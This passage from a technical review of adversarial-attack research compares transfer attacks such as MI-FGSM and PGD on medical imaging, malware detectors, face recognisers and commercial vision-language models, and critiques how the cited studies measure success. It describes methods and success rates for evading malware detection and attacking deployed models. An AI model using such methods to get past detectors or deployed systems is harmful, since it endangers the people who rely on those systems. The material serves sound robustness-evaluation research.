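- A white-box attack with a limit of 128 leaves accuracy above chance. Mądry and colleagues point out that a limit above half the pixel range allows an attack to turn any picture uniformly grey, so no model can really resist such an attack.

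### The case for transfer tests as the realistic ones

White-box tests assume an attacker who has the model's weights, but a company that offers its model only as an online service does not release them. Tramèr and colleagues accept that white-box security is the stronger and preferable goal, but call black-box security "a reasonable and more tractable goal for deployed ML models". Defending against black-box attacks can also reduce accuracy less. Ensemble adversarial training raised Inception-ResNet v2's error rate on unaltered images by only 0.6 percentage points and cut its highest error rate under transferred attacks from 44.4% to 27.0%. The CIFAR-10 network trained on PGD was 87.3% accurate on unaltered images, while the same architecture reached 95.2% with ordinary training. Djilani and colleagues also regard simple adversarial training as a highly effective baseline defence for systems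 accessed through an API.

This is a good reason to report transfer results, but not to rely on MI-FGSM from an ordinary surrogate. A real attacker can send queries to an online service, and Square, which uses such queries, succeeded almost ten times as often as MI-FGSM on the defended ResNet-50. The attacker can also download a robust model to use as the surrogate. Doing so raised one transfer attack's success rate on Swin-L from 0.5% to 8.2%.

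A defence with high average accuracy can still fail against particular attacks. In the 2017 competition, the winning defence had an average accuracy of 95.3% but fell to 11.8% against some attacks. The best defence by worst-case accuracy, which randomly altered each image before passing it to the ensemble-trained Inception-ResNet v2, never fell below 53.6%. Designers of a private model who want to report only black-box results should include a strong transfer attack, a robust surrogate and a query-based attack, and give the worst result as well as the average.

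## Using the attacks beyond ImageNet classifiers

On ordinary ImageNet classifiers with a perturbation limit of 16/255, MI-FGSM usually transfers better than FGSM and I-FGSM. Studies from 2025 and 2026 have run the same attacks on medical images, features of computer programs, faces, and models that combine images with text. They show that a setting borrowed from ImageNet can easily distort results, but they don't establish a general ranking of the baselines.

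### Medical images

In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) attacked models on four medical image datasets, covering tissue slides, skin lesions, retinas and chest X-rays. They used four convolutional networks and three vision transformers, and tested each surrogate's examples only on models from the same one of these two groups. They ran seven attacks (FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD, MI-FGSM, NI-FGSM, VMI-FGSM and an ensemble attack) with perturbation limits of 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 out of 255.

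The usual ranking disappeared, with all six single-surrogate attacks averaging between 80.5% and 81.4% success on the victim models. Varying the limit from 2 to 32 also made little difference. Average success stayed between 75.5% and 79.0% on convolutional victims and between 91.4% and 92.8% on transformers.

Both results probably reflect the models more than the attacks. Curl and colleagues used ImageNet weights without fine-tuning them, so the networks had never learned to distinguish skin lesions. Three of the collections have five, seven and nine labels, so a model guessing at random would be wrong 80%, 86% and 89% of the time, respectively, before any attack. The success rate includes these errors, so an attack that did nothing might have scored about 80%. The paper does not give the error rate for unaltered images.

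The ensemble attack stands out with a black-box rate of 92.3%, but it combined the gradients of all the surrogates in a family, and the same networks served as victims. If the ensemble included the victim, the attack was white-box, which would explain why its reported white-box rate was almost the same, at 93.4%. The remaining gap could come from the mix of models, since transformers make up three of the seven white-box pairs but only six of the 18 black-box pairs.

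The study also measured SSIM, the L2 norm and the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR). PSNR puts the RMS change per pixel value on a logarithmic scale:

PSNR = 20 · log₁₀(255 / RMS change) decibels

An RMS change of 7 gives a PSNR of 31.2 decibels, and a change of 16 gives 24.0. For images of the same size, PSNR and the L2 norm rank perturbations in opposite orders, so reporting one of them is enough. SSIM's rank correlation with the L2 norm was almost as strong, at −0.975, but most of that agreement probably comes from pooling results from perturbation limits between 2 and 32. Comparing attacks at a single limit would better test what SSIM adds.

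None of the three measures had more than a weak correlation with success. Curl and colleagues conclude that the success rate alone is an inadequate measure of risk. This is right, because an error at a limit of 2 is more worrying than one at 32, where a doctor could see the noise. But the weak correlations are poor evidence for it if most of the errors existed before the attack.

### Malware features

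*Beyond the Efficiency-Efficacy Dilemma* (Alevcan, Ali and colleagues, 2026) attacks a malware detector that receives 30 numbers about each Windows program, such as its size, its number of sections and whether it has a digital signature. The detector is a random forest, which combines the answers of 200 decision trees. A forest has no useful gradient, so the team trained a small neural network on the forest's answers and used it as the surrogate. This breaks the strict rule for transfer attacks, which doesn't allow the attacker to query the victim model.

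The team rescaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1, so ε = 0.15 allows a change of up to 0.15 standard deviations. If file sizes had a standard deviation of 2 megabytes, the attack could add or remove up to 300 kilobytes. If the number of sections had a standard deviation of 2, the attack could raise it by 0.3, but a program can't have a fraction of a section. Features also depend on each other, since adding a section changes the file size. Pixels have neither problem, because any combination of values is a valid image. The team did not turn the altered features back into working programs, and it describes its results as an upper bound on transfer.

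FGSM's success rate peaked at 52.89% (ε = 0.15) and PGD's at 45.19% (ε = 0.20). FGSM did better at all eight values of ε tested. Both rates include the 11.8% of unaltered programs that the forest already misclassified.

PGD also made smaller perturbations, with an L2 norm 16% to 23% below FGSM's at the same limit. Because FGSM's RMS change equals ε, it is possible to estimate, by interpolating between the published results, how FGSM would have done with perturbations the size of PGD's:

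| Limit for PGD | PGD's RMS change | PGD success | FGSM success, same limit | FGSM success, same RMS change |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.05 | 0.040 | 27.8% | 32.1% | 30.3% |
| 0.10 | 0.078 | 36.2% | 45.4% | 39.7% |
| 0.15 | 0.116 | 43.7% | 52.9% | 47.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.154 | 45.2% | 52.7% | 52.9% |

Perturbation size explains only part of FGSM's lead. Matching the size removes roughly half of the lead at the first three limits and none at 0.20. With 1,195 test programs, each success rate has a margin of error of up to 2.8 points, so the 7.7-point lead in the last row is unlikely to be due to chance.

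Alevcan and colleagues attribute FGSM's lead to PGD overfitting to the surrogate, but their data don't support this. Their transferability score is the success rate on the forest divided by the success rate on the surrogate. Dividing the forest's rates by these scores gives a surrogate success rate of about 66% for both attacks at every limit. If PGD had overfitted, it should have done better than FGSM on the surrogate. A constant rate also contradicts the paper's statement that success on the surrogate rose with the limit, so the scores may contain an error.

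About half the programs were harmless, and the success rate also counts those that the forest flagged as malware. Such errors are of little use to someone trying to get malware past a detector, so the share of malware that the forest missed is more relevant. At ε = 0.15, that share rose from 10.7% to 52.5% under FGSM and to 43.6% under PGD.

### Face recognition

A face recogniser turns a photograph into a list of numbers called an embedding. It treats two photographs as showing the same person if the cosine similarity of their embeddings is above a threshold. Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026), in *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, studied attacks that people could use to stop recognisers from matching their photographs. An attack succeeds if the similarity between the altered and unaltered photographs falls below the threshold.

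Most published tests shrink the whole photograph to the recogniser's input size. Deployed systems first locate five points on the face, then rotate, scale and crop the picture so that these points land in standard positions. Parlayıcı and colleagues scored the same altered files both ways. They made the examples on three recognisers and tested them on a fourth, using 300 photographs and averaging over the four possible victims. TI-FGSM and DI-FGSM add shifting and random resizing to the attack, and TIP-IM is an earlier privacy method that computes its perturbation on the aligned face:

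| Attack | Limit | Whole photograph | Aligned face |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MI-FGSM | 16/255 | 60.2% | 38.3% |
| TI-FGSM | 16/255 | 64.7% | 46.8% |
| DI-FGSM | 16/255 | 75.1% | 64.3% |
| TIP-IM | 12/255 | 17.8% | 42.9% |

TIP-IM looks by far the weakest attack on whole photographs, but on aligned faces it beats MI-FGSM despite having a smaller limit. A study that used only whole photographs would be wrong about which of the two better protects people against a deployed system.

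Cropping caused little of MI-FGSM's loss. In a separate breakdown of a 30.9-point loss, cropping accounted for 4.7 points and resampling for 26.6. Resizing samples the original image at particular positions, and MI-FGSM had tuned its perturbation to those positions. Shifting them by half an output pixel cut its success rate on one recogniser from 66.0% to 10.5%.

The surrogate's preprocessing matters too. MI-FGSM lost 36% of its measured success in the table, where each surrogate used its own published preprocessing. In the main run, on 1,000 older example files, its success fell by 56%, from 54.8% to 24.4%. On three newer recognisers, which no attack had used as surrogates, success on the main run's files fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. Including the alignment step when computing the gradient raised success on aligned faces to 74.6% for the original four recognisers and 47.3% for the newer three.

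Testing at a different perturbation limit could have hidden the problem. Alignment lowered MI-FGSM's success rate by only 2.7 points at 8/255, where the attack rarely succeeded anyway, and by 5.2 points at 32/255, where it nearly always did. At 16/255, the drop was 22.2 points. The similarity scores changed much more evenly, rising by 0.030, 0.028 and 0.037 respectively when the system aligned the face. Parlayıcı and colleagues therefore recommend also reporting the change in similarity, which doesn't depend on a threshold.

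They also found that many papers reuse thresholds first published by 2021. These thresholds should wrongly match 1% of pairs of different people, but on whole photographs they wrongly match 2.3% to 5.4%. This makes impersonation, where the altered photograph has to match someone else, look easier than it is. Correcting the threshold lowered the success of two published impersonation attacks from 30.2% to 14.1% and from 31.6% to 14.7%. With correct thresholds, alignment did not clearly weaken either attack, so the large losses from alignment apply to avoiding a match and not to impersonation.

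### Vision-language models

A vision-language model processes images and text together, for example to describe an image or find its caption. It often has no fixed list of labels, so attacks usually replace the cross-entropy loss with the similarity between embeddings. Let E(x) be the surrogate's embedding of image x, and let x′ be the adversarial image. An untargeted attack lowers the similarity between E(x′) and E(x), while a targeted attack raises the similarity between E(x′) and the embedding of another image.

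This change of loss can make the baselines fail. At the start of an untargeted attack, x′ equals x and the similarity is at its maximum of 1, so the gradient is zero. FGSM and I-FGSM then have no direction to follow, and MI-FGSM divides by zero. PGD avoids this by starting from a random point. It is therefore the better default here, although a random start brings little benefit on ImageNet classifiers. Face-recognition attacks that compare a photograph with itself have the same problem, but targeted attacks avoid it because the two pictures differ from the beginning.

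Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, tested targeted attacks on three commercial models, using 100 images from the 2017 competition. They asked each model to describe the altered picture and the target picture, and counted the attack as successful if a language model rated the similarity of the two descriptions above 0.3. A baseline that simply matched the whole picture's embedding succeeded on 0% to 2% of images at a perturbation limit of 16. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 did not improve its results.

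The paper's own attack takes I-FGSM steps at the same limit but matches the pictures differently and uses three surrogates. It succeeded on 95%, 78% and 29% of images, depending on the victim. Of the matching schemes compared, whole-picture matching reached the highest similarity to the target but transferred worst, which resembles the overfitting seen on classifiers.

Untargeted attacks on retrieval, the task of matching pictures with captions, typically use a much smaller limit. *Reorienting Adversarial Optimization for Transferable Vision-Language Attacks* (2026) uses 2/255 for images and a separate limit of 1 for text. *HQA-VLAttack* (2026) also uses 2/255 for images, running PGD for ten steps of 0.5/255. With the model ALBEF as the surrogate, its PGD attack succeeded 76.7% and 86.3% of the time on ALBEF itself in two retrieval tests, but only 12.5% to 23.5% of the time on three other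 models. Changing the text worked better. With TCL as the surrogate, a word-replacement attack succeeded 35.3% to 61.3% of the time on the other models, compared with 10.8% to 23.1% for PGD on the images.

The number of steps varies even more. *Revisiting CroPA* (2025) describes a PGD attack on a model's image encoder at 16/255 that takes 1,701 steps of 1/255, rather than the usual ten steps, because success was still improving noticeably up to about that point.

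Some studies keep a classification score by asking the model to name a category. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), for example, tells the model to reply with only the category name. Even then, the success rate depends on how success is defined. *Boosting the Local Invariance for Better Adversarial Transferability* (Liu and Wang, 2025) tested MI-FGSM examples from a ResNet-50 on three commercial image-recognition services at 16/255. The average success rate was 55.4% based on the top label alone and 26.7% based on the top five.

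### What to reset for a new kind of input

| Input | Limit | Loss | Preprocessing | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical images | Small enough that a specialist would give the same diagnosis | Cross-entropy, or a separate loss for each finding if an image can have several | The intensity scaling and resizing used in the clinic | A new error by a model trained for the task |
| Program features | A range for each feature that a working program can reach | The detector's loss, or a surrogate's if the detector has no gradient | Extracting the features again from the altered program | The program still works and the detector misses it |
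| Faces | A change that people would accept in their own photographs | Similarity between embeddings | Detection, alignment and cropping | Similarity crosses a threshold set for the same preprocessing |
| Pictures with text | Separate limits for pixels and words | Similarity between embeddings, or the loss on a category name | The victim's usual resizing and cropping | A wrong match or answer, judged by a rule fixed beforehand |

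The researcher should set the perturbation limit according to what a change means for the input, not by which value best separates the attacks. They should also quickly check that the gradient of the loss is not zero at the starting point. If the victim's exact preprocessing is unknown, they can test the finished examples with several plausible versions and report both the worst result and the average.

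The success rule also needs the usual controls, which are unaltered inputs and inputs with random changes of the same size as the attack's. These controls are especially important when a language model judges the answers, because two descriptions of the same picture can differ even without an attack.
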